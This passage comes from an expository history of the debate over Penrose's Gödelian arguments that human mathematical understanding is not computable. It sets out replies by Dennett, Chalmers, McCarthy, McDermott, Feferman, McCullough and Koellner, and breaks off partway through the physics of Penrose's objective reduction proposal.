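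If an obscure algorithm determines what seems obvious to mathematicians, then, as a defender of Penrose could point out, they indirectly rely on rules they don't understand. That would be an uncomfortable discovery, but Penrose needed it to be impossible, and the way mathematicians write proofs does not show that it is.

David Chalmers, then at Indiana University, doubted that mathematicians share a single algorithm. They disagree about whether the axiom of choice, which allows one to pick a member from each of infinitely many sets without giving a rule, is true, and they disagree more about other questions in set theory. Chalmers argued that an algorithm with such vague boundaries has no definite Gödel sentence. He conceded that a shared algorithm was perhaps plausible for number theory, which is the part Penrose needed, since Gödel sentences are statements about whole numbers. The concession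 is smaller than it looks, because adding axioms to set theory can also settle new questions about whole numbers, such as whether the old axioms were consistent.

Doyle objected that Penrose also assumed that the shared system stays the same. People agree on proofs once they have learned of them, but learning can change what they can recognise. By the time mathematicians contemplate a Gödel sentence, their system may no longer be the one the sentence is about. Lewis had made much the same point about Lucas and his accuser. A defender of Penrose can reply that a fixed rule for learning is itself a single algorithm. But, as with Turing's teachable machine, the rule does not determine what mathematicians will learn from outside.

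### Dennett and the chess program

The philosopher Daniel Dennett published his objection in *The Times Literary Supplement* in the autumn of 1989 and shortened it for the 1990 commentary. He was willing to grant that no algorithm for mathematical insight exists, and he compared recognising a mathematical truth with achieving checkmate.

Chess is a finite game, because its rules end pointless games as draws. In principle, then, there is an algorithm that works through every possible game and guarantees either checkmate or a draw. It is useless in practice, since the possible lines of play outnumber the atoms in the universe. Actual chess programs examine only some of the possibilities and take chances on the rest. No one can prove that such a program will win, and strictly speaking it is only an algorithm for playing legal chess, but Dennett said you could safely bet your life that the best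 of them would always beat him. The following argument is therefore fallacious:

1. X is superbly capable of achieving checkmate.
2. No practical algorithm is guaranteed to achieve checkmate.
3. Therefore X does not owe its ability to an algorithm.

Dennett attributed to Penrose the inference that, because mathematicians are superb at recognising mathematical truth and no algorithm is guaranteed to recognise it, their ability does not come from an algorithm. He compared this to the same inference about achieving checkmate. Both premises may be true while mathematicians' brains still run an algorithm for something else that happens to recognise mathematical truths very well. Dennett guessed that this was an algorithm for trying to stay alive, which as a by-product became good at recognising friends, food, sound arguments and mathematical truths.

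This develops the point about infallibility that Turing made in 1947. If a program for judging mathematical statements is very reliable but sometimes accepts a false one, its output is not sound, so an argument that assumes soundness does not apply to it. Penrose's best answer is that mathematicians can find and correct their errors and settle on a shared view, which is more than having a high success rate. Dennett asked whether this was meant as an observed fact, and what evidence there was that they always can. Because of Gödel's second theorem, Penrose could not prove it mathematically without presupposing that the mathematical community is not a formal system.

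Dennett's chess argument shows that Penrose's conclusion does not follow, but it gives no independent evidence that brains run algorithms. Dennett's story about survival only sketches how brains might have come to do mathematics.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer supported Penrose with an example of a judgement that seemed hard to mechanise. A parent in a jungle must choose whether to let a child swim in the river or climb trees. In the past hundred years a crocodile has killed one child and falls from trees have killed a dozen, but yesterday a crocodile ate the neighbour's child. A program that simply updates its figures now counts two deaths in the river and still rates the river safer than the trees. The parent suspects that crocodiles have moved in and disregards the old figures. Gigerenzer knew of no general algorithm for deciding when to stop trusting an algorithm. This was a real problem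 for the statistical methods he had in mind, but Dennett's objection applies here too, because parents have no guaranteed method either and may be relying on rules that usually work.

### Uncomputable physics and computable thought

Penrose surveyed physics partly to find a physical basis for mathematical insight. He also wanted to show that the known laws do not guarantee that everything in nature is computable, so nobody is entitled to assume that the brain is. Doyle agreed that something in nature might not be computable, but said that this would not settle anything about thinking.

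Doyle's example was the flip-flop, an electronic circuit that stores a 0 or a 1 by settling into one of two stable states. He wrote that the equations describing its voltages in full detail are probably uncomputable. Yet engineers build computers out of flip-flops, and the digital computations these machines perform are computable. A user only needs to know which state each circuit is in, and the design keeps the finer details from making any difference. A brain might likewise depend on uncomputable physics at a small scale and still think in a computable way. Chalmers similarly observed that neurons might behave algorithmically even if electrons do not.

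The flip-flop matters less if the Gödelian argument has already succeeded. In that case something uncomputable must affect thought, and the remaining task is to find out how. Without the Gödelian argument, though, uncomputable laws of physics would give no reason to think that minds can do anything a computer can't. Doyle added that Penrose should have considered whether engineers could use such laws to build a device that evaluates an uncomputable function and that an ordinary computer could consult.

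He also noticed that Penrose used "nonalgorithmic" in more than one sense. Sometimes it meant that no algorithm exists, and sometimes it meant that nobody could find one, understand it or run it in a reasonable time. Gödel's theorem applies only to the first sense. Many of the book's examples from ordinary experience, such as taking in a symphony at once or deciding what to have for dinner, show at most that people are not aware of following an algorithm.

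### McCarthy's imagined program

John McCarthy of Stanford, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, reviewed the book for the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. McCarthy (1990) complained that Penrose's arguments did not refer to forty years of research in the field, particularly work on nonmonotonic reasoning, in which learning a new fact can make a program withdraw a conclusion. If a car won't start, for instance, such a program assumes only the faults needed to explain the symptoms, and revises that assumption when another symptom appears.

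To answer the Gödelian argument, the reviewer made up a conversation between Penrose and a mathematics program. Penrose asks the program which logical system it uses and promises to produce a true sentence that the program can't prove. The program makes him the same offer. Penrose says that he doesn't use a fixed system, and the program answers that it doesn't have to either, although it usually works in a version of set theory. It compares his challenge to a contest to name the largest number in which it has to go first. It is also willing to strengthen arithmetic repeatedly by adding statements of confidence in its earlier systems, continuing through the transfinite ordinals that Good had discussed.

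Penrose then objects that no program can list all the ordinals required. But if he supplies a notation for an ordinal, the program will assign the resulting system the same confidence it assigns the notation. If he would rather judge the notation himself, the program will derive the system's consequences, and he can decide how much to believe them.

McCarthy attacked the widespread intuition that a program is confined to one set of axioms and can't reason about them from outside. Forming a Gödel sentence takes one line of LISP, the programming language he had invented. A program that works in set theory can reason about other formal systems and prove Gödel's theorem as an ordinary theorem. McCarthy thought that a program with human ability would also have to give credence to unproved conjectures, as mathematicians did with the axiom of choice.

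Lucas's old reply still applies to part of this, because everything the program asserts unconditionally belongs to one formal system if it runs without outside help and never retracts anything. McCarthy's program avoids this problem by asserting little unconditionally and letting the other speaker supply the rest. But an equally careful human mathematician would have to say the same things, so neither side gains an advantage. McCarthy did not claim that anyone could yet write such a program. He thought that an interesting general conversation at human level was beyond the AI of his day and that reaching human-level AI might take a long time.

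### Penrose's responses

Penrose replied to the commentators at the end of the 1990 issue. He wrote of his adverse critics that "None seem to have grasped the full import of the Gödelian argument", and he blamed himself for not explaining it more clearly. Lucas later quoted this passage.

Penrose had a case against some of his critics. Chalmers, for example, suggested that people accept Gödel sentences because they have a built-in faith that their mathematics is consistent, and that engineers could build the same faith into a machine. But adding that faith gives the machine a different, larger system, and Penrose was asking about the whole of whatever system mathematicians use. His summary had also already addressed the suggestions that different mathematicians follow different algorithms and that they follow one they can't identify. He answered the second by appealing to the openness of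 mathematical proof, an answer Butterfield rejected.

The summary does not answer Dennett, who had found it disconcerting that the book did not address reliable but fallible algorithms. It also does not explain how mathematicians could be sure that a system as strong as all their methods combined is consistent. In 1993 the journal printed further commentary, some on Gödel and some on quantum theory, and Penrose (1993) responded again in *An emperor still without mind*. He answered his critics at much greater length the following year in *Shadows of the Mind*.

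### Maynard Smith and the general reader

The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in March 1990, was more sympathetic than most of the specialists. Like Penrose, he found that new ideas often came to him whole and in geometrical form, with the logical checking later, although he admitted that ideas he felt sure of sometimes turned out to be false. He also had biological reasons for doubting that the brain is only a digital computer. An owl's brain contains overlaid maps of what the owl sees and hears, which match point for point. He found this arrangement hard to explain unless the brain calculates with the layout itself, as someone might measure the distance between two towns by laying matchsticks across a map.

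This only partly supports Penrose. A brain that works with maps does not work like a digital computer, but Maynard Smith expected a computer to reach the same answers by its own methods. He knew of little evidence for quantum computing in the brain, and he expected a typical neuron to behave as predictably as a transistor because it adds up many inputs. He was also puzzled that Penrose wanted consciousness to be a cause of behaviour in addition to the physical events in the brain.

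Maynard Smith found Penrose's explanation of Gödel's theorem by far the clearest he had met. He had thought of the theorem as a limit on formal systems, and had not appreciated that a human mind might perceive the truth of a statement the system can't settle. His reaction helps explain why the argument was so persuasive to people outside logic. The theorem is true and surprising, readers can follow Penrose's account of it, and by the end they seem to themselves to be doing what the machine can't. Boolos located the doubtful assumption in a brief remark of Penrose's that a formal system "should" not be so badly constructed as to prove false statements. Any sensible reader would agree with this without noticing that it matters whether the system really is well constructed.

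The rest of the book was harder to judge. Dennett admired Penrose's efforts to let readers see everything for themselves, but thought that by the chapter on quantum mechanics they had to take his word for which strange options made sense. They had good reason to trust him after two hundred pages of excellent exposition. The book won Britain's Science Book Prize in 1990. Maynard Smith predicted that physicists would like it, that biologists and AI researchers would not, and that the people who liked it best would probably be those who did not understand it. He had learned that most people do not want to see themselves as robots that exist to preserve their genes. He doubted that they would want to be digital computers either, and now a scientist with impeccable credentials was telling them that they were not.

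## Shadows of the Mind and the logicians' replies, from 1994

In the first half of *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose answered twenty objections to his earlier reasoning and then added a new argument. The online journal *PSYCHE* printed nine reviews of the book, and Penrose replied to them in January 1996. Penrose (1996) recalled that he had once been close to believing in strong AI, but had also been uneasy about hearsay that some mathematical truths lie beyond human reason. As a graduate student at Cambridge in 1952 or 1953, he sat in on a logic course and was delighted to learn that Gödel had not shown this, but had shown how to go beyond any system of rules that one trusts. This convinced him that understanding is not computation, and in 1996 he still considered it the real reason for his view. He wrote the longer arguments for people who were not persuaded.

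### The first argument as a statement about halting

The 1994 version of the first argument concerns computations that never stop. Number all the computations that take a single whole number as input, and write C_q(n) for computation number q running on input n. Suppose that mathematicians' methods for showing that computations never stop amount to a procedure A. Given the numbers q and n, A stops only if C_q(n) never stops. (A may also run for ever when C_q(n) never stops, in which case it leaves the question open.) A is sound if it never stops when it shouldn't. Penrose then reasoned as follows:

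1. Look at what A does when its two numbers are the same. A(n,n) depends only on n, so it is one of the computations on the list. Let its number be k, so that A(n,n) is the same computation as C_k(n) for every n.
2. Now let n be k. A(k,k) is the same computation as C_k(k).
3. Suppose A(k,k) stops. Since A is sound, C_k(k) never stops. But C_k(k) is A(k,k), which has just stopped, so the supposition is false.
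4. Therefore A(k,k) never stops, which means that C_k(k) never stops.

Anyone who knows that A is sound can follow these steps and conclude that C_k(k) never stops. A can't signal this, because it would have to stop to do so. Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not use a knowably sound algorithm to find out what is true.

The logician Solomon Feferman recognised the proof as a variant of Turing's proof about the halting problem. *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (Feferman, 1995) also listed several technical slips elsewhere in the book. For example, Penrose had credited Rosser with Gödel's second theorem and misclassified the statement that a system has a certain property stronger than consistency. Penrose accepted these corrections, and the two men agreed that they did not affect his main case.

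Penrose used the name P-sentence for a statement that a particular computation never halts. Con(F) is a P-sentence because it means that a search through the proofs of F for a contradiction never halts. His argument requires A to be sound only about P-sentences, which for a formal system with enough arithmetic is equivalent to being consistent. Suppose F proves that a computation never halts when in fact it does. F can verify the finite run that ends in halting, so it also proves that the computation halts and is therefore inconsistent.

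None of the reviewers disputed Penrose's conclusion. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, and McDermott (1995), in *Penrose is Wrong*, both considered it correct but no threat to artificial intelligence. A mechanist can accept it and say that the algorithm mathematicians use is unsound, or that it is sound but nobody can know this. Penrose tried to rule out both possibilities in the book's long third chapter.

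### Algorithms that nobody can check

Gödel had allowed that someone might come across a machine that proves exactly what mathematicians can prove, without anyone being able to see that it is sound. Penrose considered this far-fetched. If such a machine is a formal system, he argued, mathematicians can look at its axioms and rules. They must find each axiom evident, since they accept everything the system proves, and they would hardly rely on basic rules of inference they consider dubious. If they can see that the axioms are true and the rules valid, they can see that the system is sound.

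Chalmers found this one of the least convincing sections in the book. The algorithm in question might simulate a whole brain, taking in a statement and eventually answering yes or no. A logician can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the resulting "rules" may be about as complicated as the brain itself. People would not have to consider these rules dubious, because they would be unable to assess them. Chalmers added that people might clearly see that their everyday methods are sound and still be unable to assess the methods they use when they count far into the transfinite ordinals. The Gödelian argument gets its force from these transfinite cases.

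Penrose replied that he had meant to show only that it is hard to see where such a machine could have come from, not that it is logically impossible. If natural selection produced the machine, it would have to correctly answer questions that the standard axioms of set theory can't settle, since mathematicians can go beyond those axioms by Gödel's method. No such question affected whether our remote ancestors survived. Penrose thought it more likely that selection favoured a general ability to understand, which also turned out to work for mathematics. This explanation is plausible, but it works equally well if the ability is computable.

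The other possible origin is deliberate construction. Here Penrose had a new answer to the idea that machines might escape the argument by learning. He granted that engineers might train a robot with neural networks, genetic algorithms and random inputs until its program was too complicated for anyone to understand. But the engineers would know the training procedure. If they also simulated the robot's surroundings, the procedure and the simulation would together form one algorithm, and the Gödelian argument could start from that. Turing had relied on the fact that a machine's program does not determine what people will teach it, and Penrose dealt with this by including the teachers in the simulation.

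McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, asked how much the simulation would have to contain. If a mathematician took up the subject because of a beloved third-grade teacher, the simulation would have to include that teacher. Penrose also wanted to run all the possible versions of his robots to average out chance events, which McDermott thought would require simulating billions of copies of the entire universe. He was willing to grant even that, since the argument concerns what is possible in principle, but he did not grant that anyone could know such a computation to be sound. His point also holds for much smaller simulations, since someone can know exactly how a robot was trained without knowing that it will never make a mistake.

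### Errors and how to filter them

McDermott's main objection was that mathematicians make mistakes, and so do not embody a sound algorithm of any sort. In 1879 A. B. Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to give neighbouring countries different colours on any map, and nobody pointed out the flaw in print until 1890. Penrose wanted to count only conclusions that mathematicians regard as unassailable, but McDermott could not see how an informal standard could be guaranteed to be accurate.

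McDermott also thought that Penrose had confused two kinds of formal system. A computer follows exact rules about which state comes next, but the sentences it prints need not be consistent. A programmer could easily write a program that answers "P and not-P" to most inputs and still answers sensibly when asked whether the earth is flat. So if someone showed McDermott a program that supposedly embodied him, he would have no reason to think that its conclusions were always correct, and good reason to think that they were not.

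Penrose replied that mathematical errors are correctable because they can be measured against an impersonal standard. He asked how purely computational beings could strive towards a standard that is beyond computation, as mathematicians seem to do when they look for the idea behind a faulty proof and repair it. He also warned that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, most of science would collapse with it. Chalmers partly sided with Penrose. He wrote that if unsoundness were the only way out of the argument, no sound system could duplicate certain parts of our arithmetical competence. He thought this conclusion would be remarkable and did not believe it.

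In the book, Penrose went further and tried to show that one could filter out the errors mechanically. McDermott called the reasoning ingenious and restated it. In his version, a community of mathematicians spends 500 years deciding whether some computation with a short description ever halts, and then another 500 years looking for mistakes. The assumptions are that no wrong answer survives this process and that a longer period is enough for longer problems.

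A program could simulate the community working on every problem up to a certain length, and collect the surviving answers and their logical consequences. Given the description of a computation, it would halt if these included the statement that the computation never halts when applied to its own description. Raising the length limit hardly lengthens the program's own description, because the limit appears there only as a number. With a high enough limit, the community will therefore have considered whether this program halts when applied to its own description. If the community settled on "never halts", the program would find that answer and halt, making the answer wrong. A reliable community therefore can't settle the question, although someone outside who knew it was reliable could.

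McDermott accepted this as a theorem about reliable methods. But to use it against a machine, one has to know the program for the entire community and know that it is reliable whatever random events occur. He imagined having a CD-ROM with the program for a computerised version of the mathematician Gauss. This would not help, because the construction also needs the other mathematicians and a large part of their environment.

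Penrose dismissed the computerised Gauss as a tangent. He thought that anyone who relies on errors to escape the argument must explain a "conspiracy" that prevents every computational procedure from removing the errors from a finite set of statements. But as McDermott had noted, for any finite set of questions, there is a program that contains a table of the correct answers. The difficulty is being certain that a particular table or filter is correct. A filter that almost certainly removes every error would be good enough for mathematics, but Penrose's contradiction follows only if people are certain that no errors remain.

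### How people and programs come to trust a system

Feferman considered a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but Penrose's argument did not strengthen that view. He pointed out that mathematicians find proofs by combining heuristic reasoning, insight and inspiration, rather than by running through all possible derivations until one ends in the right statement. Only a finished proof can be checked mechanically. He agreed with Penrose that this work depends on understanding, which he thought machines could not share. Turing machines and formal systems are equivalent, but in his view this equivalence gives a misleading picture of how people reach theorems.

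Feferman also questioned Penrose's claim that people know a system is sound by understanding what its symbols are about and seeing that its axioms are true. He described another way, from proof theory, the mathematical study of proofs. Logicians can often show that a powerful system is consistent if some other system is, and they may have better reasons for trusting the other one. By 1995 it appeared that all the mathematics used in science could be justified in this way on the basis of PA. Penrose's way is more doubtful for set theory, because it is unclear whether the axioms describe a definite collection of objects. Gödel had said in a 1933 lecture that the Platonism these axioms presuppose "cannot satisfy any critical mind".

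Penrose replied that his argument only needs P-sentences, and that almost everyone thinks these are definitely true or false. This answers the worry about truth but not entirely the one about knowledge because, as Penrose acknowledged, people sometimes need beliefs about very large sets to establish a P-sentence.

In *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, his review of the new book, McCarthy (1995) objected again that Penrose did not let programs reason about formal systems from outside. His most down-to-earth example was a robot that has to decide whether it knows somebody's telephone number. If the robot concludes that it doesn't know the number and can't work it out, it is claiming that its beliefs don't imply any particular number. Inconsistent beliefs imply everything, so the robot is also claiming that its beliefs are consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, it can't prove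 this from those beliefs alone.

McCarthy's solution was to let the robot reason that if its beliefs are consistent, the number doesn't follow from them. Such a program can reason about its own soundness without proving it. Like Lucas in Putnam's argument, it can prove the conditional but has to take the consistency on trust. McCarthy doubted that much human thought outside computability theory could depend on anything as advanced as how far someone can count into the ordinals.

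### Penrose's second argument

The new argument in *Shadows of the Mind* does not require anyone to know beforehand that a system is sound. Penrose presented it indirectly, partly as a dialogue between a robot mathematician and its maker. Chalmers was the only reviewer to discuss it in detail. This astonished Penrose, who regarded the argument as the core of his case.

Let "I am F" be short for the claim that F proves exactly what human mathematicians can in principle establish. Let F′ be the system F with "I am F" added as an axiom. The argument then goes as follows:

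1. Suppose I am F. Whatever I can establish is true, so F is sound.
2. On the same supposition, the added axiom is true. Adding a truth to a sound system gives another sound system, so F′ is sound.
3. A sound system is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, G(F′) is therefore true, and F′ does not prove it.
4. In steps 1 to 3, I have established a conditional: if I am F, then G(F′) is true. To do this, I did not have to know whether I am F.
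5. If I am F, then F proves everything I can establish, including this conditional.
6. F′ includes everything in F and also has "I am F" as an axiom. It can put the axiom and the conditional together, and so it proves G(F′).
7. This contradicts step 3, so I am not F. Nothing in the argument depended on which system F was, so I am not any formal system.

Putnam had objected that Lucas could not know whether a complicated system is consistent. Here, if I suppose that I am F and trust my own reasoning, I can conclude that F is consistent without examining it, even if F is as complicated as a brain.

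Chalmers restated the argument with the stronger supposition that I *know* I am F, and so drew the weaker conclusion that I can't know which system I am. Even this would threaten AI, because neuroscientists could then never discover that a person's reasoning matches some particular system. Penrose insisted that he needed only the supposition that I am F. Chalmers was tempted to ask why F couldn't go through the same reasoning itself, but he admitted that he could not think of a decisive refutation, and he thought the argument free of the obvious flaws in Lucas's.

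### The paradox of knowing one's own soundness

Step 4 requires me to have established that whatever I can establish is true. It is not enough that my reasoning is in fact sound, because F has to prove the conditional on the grounds that I have established it, and the conditional rests on that claim. Chalmers came to think that the claim causes the contradiction by itself, whether or not I am a formal system. The logician Daryl McCullough had suggested to him a proof of this, adapted from a result of Martin Löb's.

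Take any reasoner that can do arithmetic and think about its own conclusions. Write B(X) for "I can establish X", and ⊥ for an obvious falsehood such as 0 = 1. Chalmers made four assumptions:

- (a) If the reasoner can establish X, it can establish B(X).
- (b) It knows that it can draw simple inferences: if B(X) and B(X → Y), then B(Y).
- (c) It knows that (a) holds of itself: if B(X), then B(B(X)).
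- (d) It can establish that it is consistent, in other words ¬B(⊥).

Gödel's method gives a sentence S for which the reasoner can establish S ↔ ¬B(S). In a slightly shortened form, the reasoner can then argue like this:

1. If B(S), then B(¬B(S)), by the equivalence together with (a) and (b).
2. If B(S), then B(B(S)), by (c).
3. So if B(S), I can establish both B(S) and its negation, and hence B(⊥).
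4. But ¬B(⊥), by (d). Therefore ¬B(S).
5. By the equivalence, S.
6. I have now established S, so B(S), by (a). This contradicts line 4.

The contradiction does not depend on computation. A reasoner that used unknown physics, or had no physical parts at all, would also reach it if it satisfied the four assumptions. Chalmers thought (d) should be given up, since the others are hard to deny and Penrose relied on assumptions like them throughout. Chalmers concluded that we may well be sound but can't know it unassailably. If so, Penrose was wrong to blame mechanism for the contradiction.

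McCullough's (1995) review, *Can Humans Escape Gödel?*, corrects the common belief that Gödel's theorem applies only to systems whose theorems a program can list. His counterexample takes the axioms of set theory and adds every true statement of arithmetic. No program can list this system's theorems, but the language of set theory can define which statements are theorems. This is enough to construct a Gödel sentence, so the system can't prove its own consistency, even though it contains all the truths of arithmetic.

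This was a difficulty for Penrose because he hoped for a scientific theory of the mind. If scientists describe the brain mathematically, they will be able to define which statements an idealised person would find unassailable. McCullough argued that they could then construct a sentence like S for people, whether or not the theory is computable. It follows that either we can't be unassailably certain of our own soundness or no mathematical theory of the mind is possible, and Penrose rejected both conclusions.

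McCullough illustrated the limitation with a thought experiment in which probes in someone's brain detect beliefs. The probes are connected to two lights, marked "yes" and "no", and each flashes as soon as the person believes that it gives the answer to a question. The experimenter asks, "Will the 'no' light flash?" If the person believes that it won't, the "no" light flashes and the belief is wrong. If the person never has false beliefs, the "no" light stays off, but the person can't believe this without making it false. Someone who reasons "I never have false beliefs, so the light won't flash" makes a mistake by relying on that premise, and can't get around the problem by thinking harder.

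It still seems odd that a mathematician who takes only justified steps can't be certain of being consistent. McCullough explained how an inconsistency could arise. A mathematician can strengthen PA one justified step at a time, as in the sequence that Good and Lucas had discussed. But if the mathematician formalizes the whole practice as one system, including the step from accepting a system to declaring it consistent, that system would be able to prove its own consistency and so would be inconsistent. To stay consistent, the mathematician must always leave some of this reasoning outside the system.

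### Penrose's reply on P-sentences

Penrose found it hard to accept that mathematicians can't trust their own methods, since the whole purpose of a proof is to produce belief. He replied that the contradiction arises only if a reasoner's assertions can be about any subject. In the relevant section of his book, he had limited them to P-sentences.

He gave the example of an oracle that asserts every true P-sentence and no false ones. It may think about anything, but it may assert only P-sentences. It may privately believe that all its assertions are true without contradiction. The sentence that caused the trouble now amounts to "the oracle never asserts this sentence". No program can list the oracle's assertions, so this is not a statement about whether some computation halts. Since it is not a P-sentence, the oracle does not have to assert it.

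Penrose was right about this. With a machine in place of the oracle, "the machine never prints this sentence" is a P-sentence, and a machine that knows its own program and trusts everything it prints does run into the contradiction. Computability is therefore relevant once the assertions are limited to P-sentences, contrary to what Chalmers had argued.

But the restriction damages the argument as Penrose restated it in the same reply. Step 5 requires F to prove "if I am F, then G(F′) is true". This is not a P-sentence, because "I am F" is a claim about what people can establish. If F only covers people's P-sentences, it does not have to prove the conditional. Stern (2018), in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, makes a similar point in a formal setting. If one limits the assumptions to statements of arithmetic, one can no longer infer that F′ is sound from the soundness of F, or that I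 can establish the conditional.

The book's version comes closer to working because it defines F′ differently, as the P-sentences that a reasoner would assert on the supposition that it is a certain machine. If the reasoner trusts everything it would assert on that supposition, it concludes that F′ is sound and so asserts G(F′), which is a P-sentence. F′ therefore contains G(F′), which restores the contradiction.

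This trust is unusual because it extends to conclusions that the reasoner reaches by relying on it. Lewis's 1979 reply to Lucas applies here too. Lewis argued that someone who learns which machine he is has grounds for trusting his earlier output, but not output that includes his own declaration of trust. A sound machine that learned its own program could therefore accept its earlier conclusions without vouching for all its later ones.

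Penrose therefore had to show that people are entitled to more trust than this machine. The oracle is entitled to that trust because he defined the oracle as always right. His evidence about people is that mathematicians are confident in their proofs and would be unreasonable not to be. This is good evidence that they trust the methods they have examined, but it does not show that they can vouch for everything they would ever conclude, including what they conclude from having vouched for it. The reply shows how a noncomputable mind could trust itself in this way without contradiction, but gives no independent reason to think that human minds do.

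### Making truth and provability precise

Penrose had said he would welcome a professional logician's opinion of these ideas. The Swedish logician Per Lindström judged the second argument inconclusive in 2001 and published further remarks on it in 2006. Shapiro (2003), in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument*, called the argument subtle and intriguing but noted that it seems to use the notions of truth and knowability without restriction. If so, its premises contradict one another. Shapiro found that the usual ways of restricting these notions either make the reasoning invalid or require assumptions that a mechanist need not accept.

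Stern's reconstruction shows how little it takes to produce the contradiction. Write K(X) for "the idealised human mind can prove X". The argument uses two principles about K:

- If K(X), then X.
- If one has derived X, one may conclude K(X).

John Myhill and Richard Montague had proved in the early 1960s that no consistent theory containing a little arithmetic can have both for all its sentences, even though each seems obviously correct. The proof uses a sentence that amounts to "nobody can prove this", much like the one in Benacerraf's appendix. Anyone who wants to save the argument has to exclude the troublesome sentences without excluding the ones that Penrose needed.

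The philosopher Peter Koellner made the most systematic attempt to find out what remains of the Gödelian argument after such repairs. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, Koellner (2018) charitably granted the argument's defenders their idealised mind. He then wrote down exact principles for what a given formal system proves, what the idealised mind can prove, and what is true. These principles make up a system called EAT, and Gödel's disjunction is provable in it.

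William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson had already shown that mechanism is consistent with the principles of EAT, so those principles cannot prove the first half of the disjunction, that the mind surpasses every machine. EAT seems to include every assumption in Lucas's argument and Penrose's 1989 argument, so Koellner hoped this result would end the debate over both. Carlson also proved in 2000 that a reasoner can consistently know that it is a machine, provided it does not know which one. This is very close to what Benacerraf had suggested in 1967.

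Penrose's second argument does not fit into EAT, because it applies truth and provability to statements that are themselves about truth and provability. Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018) therefore uses a system called DTK, which allows this and in which the disjunction is also provable. As Stern explains, step 2 of Penrose's argument goes from supposing that I am F to saying that the sentence "I am F" is true. A theory that contains its own truth predicate can't allow this seemingly trivial move for every sentence, because allowing it for "this sentence is not true" would make the theory inconsistent. One therefore has to separate the safe sentences from the paradoxical ones, and Stern reports that Koellner's work shows that the conditional in step 4 is not always one of the safe ones.

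The logician Hao Wang recorded Gödel as saying that anyone who could clear up paradoxes of this kind would get a clear proof that the mind is not a machine. Stern tested this idea by looking for a theory of truth and provability in which Penrose's general strategy succeeds. He found one that he considered otherwise reasonable, but he thought the resulting argument implausible because it depends on a pathological feature of the theory. Gödel's hope is therefore still open, although someone would first have to justify the theory.

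Koellner had doubts about the terms of the whole debate. He compared entering it to entering Kafka's castle, where one accepts an implausible scenario, after which everything proceeds rationally. In this debate, the implausible scenario is an idealised mind that makes no mistakes and never runs out of time. The arguments of Lucas, Penrose and most of their critics needed some version of this assumption.

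### Later defences

Penrose defended the argument again at the Gödel centenary in 2006 and in the resulting 2011 paper. Lucas also kept defending his own version. More recently, the computer scientist Mark Bishop has used both Penrose's argument and Searle's Chinese room to argue that computers do not understand anything.

One of Penrose's best replies in 1996 was to the philosopher Tim Maudlin, who had raised the familiar objection that a program could reproduce any person's finite output. Penrose answered that astronomers have only a finite number of observations of the planets, and a large enough program could reproduce those without containing any physics. Nobody concludes from this that we can't learn about the laws of nature from observations. And if the program just stores correct answers to mathematical questions, somebody had to find the answers first, so the programmer needed the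 ability that the program was meant to explain. This is a good defence of the idea that a noncomputable ability could show up in what people do, but to support his conclusion Penrose still needed evidence that people have such an ability.

Penrose acknowledged that it is logically possible that our mathematical understanding is unsound, or that we follow an algorithm that nobody can know or whose role in our thinking nobody can recognise. He asked whether anyone who did not already believe that the mind is a computer would find these explanations plausible, and he was puzzled that so many people assumed his argument was flawed before they had found a flaw. Chalmers had argued for a flaw rather than assuming one. But part of the disagreement was about which of the remaining possibilities was easier to believe, and that depended on what each side already thought about brains and computers.

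## The quantum theory of consciousness and its tests, 1989 to 2026

Penrose looked to quantum physics for the noncomputable process that his Gödelian arguments require. Quantum mechanics as physicists now use it can't supply one, because its predictions are computable.

### Why Penrose needs new physics

In quantum mechanics a particle can be in a superposition of several states, such as being here and being there. Each state has a number called its amplitude. Until someone makes a measurement, the Schrödinger equation determines exactly how the amplitudes change. A measurement produces only one of the possible results, with a probability equal to the squared size of its amplitude. Physicists call this change from a superposition to a single state the collapse of the wave function, or the reduction of the quantum state.

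A quantum computer works with superpositions of 0s and 1s. If it has n two-state units, or qubits, its state is described by 2ⁿ amplitudes. An ordinary program can store these numbers as accurately as it needs to, update them at every step and calculate the probability of each result. Ten qubits require 1,024 amplitudes, but 300 require more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so simulating them this way is impossible in practice. A Turing machine, however, has unlimited time and tape, so it can compute anything that a standard quantum computer can. The advantage of a quantum computer is that it is faster at some tasks, such as finding the prime factors of large numbers.

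The randomness of measurement doesn't help either. Suppose a machine with a random component answers every question of some kind correctly at least two times out of three. A program without randomness can work through the possible random outcomes, add up the probabilities for each answer, and stop when one answer has more than half of the total, which must be the correct one.

Penrose therefore needed a new theory of collapse. In his 1996 replies to reviewers, he explained that the noncomputability would lie mainly in which of the superposed states the collapse produces, not in when it happens. He admitted that his reasons for expecting this were "far from conclusive". The theory would also have to be very powerful. Like McCullough, Penrose recognised that Gödel's method is not limited to computable systems. He accepted that his argument also rules out, as models of the mind, oracle machines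 (Turing machines that can determine whether any given program halts) and more powerful machines that can solve the halting problem for weaker oracle machines.

Other quantum theories of the mind don't claim that the brain does anything noncomputable. Friedrich Beck and John Eccles proposed in 1992 that a quantum event triggers the release of chemical signals at a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, and that the mind can influence how likely that event is. The physicist Henry Stapp developed a theory in which mental effort affects the brain through the quantum Zeno effect, where frequent observation holds a system in one state. He wrote in *Decoherence, Quantum Zeno Effect, and the Efficacy of Mental Effort* that he designed the theory so that contact between the brain and its surroundings would not weaken the effect. Such contact is a much greater problem for Penrose's theory.

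### Objective reduction

*Objective reduction*, or OR, is Penrose's proposal that superpositions collapse by themselves, whether or not anyone measures them, and that gravity is the cause. According to general relativity, mass curves space and time. If a lump of matter is in a superposition of two places, there must also be a superposition of two differently curved spacetimes. The Schrödinger equation describes how a state changes over time, but the two spacetimes have no exact common standard of time. Penrose concluded that such a superposition is unstable and decays, much as a radioactive nucleus does. Its average lifetime is about

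τ ≈ ħ / E_G

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. To find E_G, one subtracts the mass distribution in one state from the distribution in the other and calculates the gravitational self-energy of the difference. If δρ is the difference in density at each point and G is Newton's constant, then in one common convention

E_G = (G/2) ∫∫ δρ(r) δρ(r′) / |r − r′| d³r d³r′

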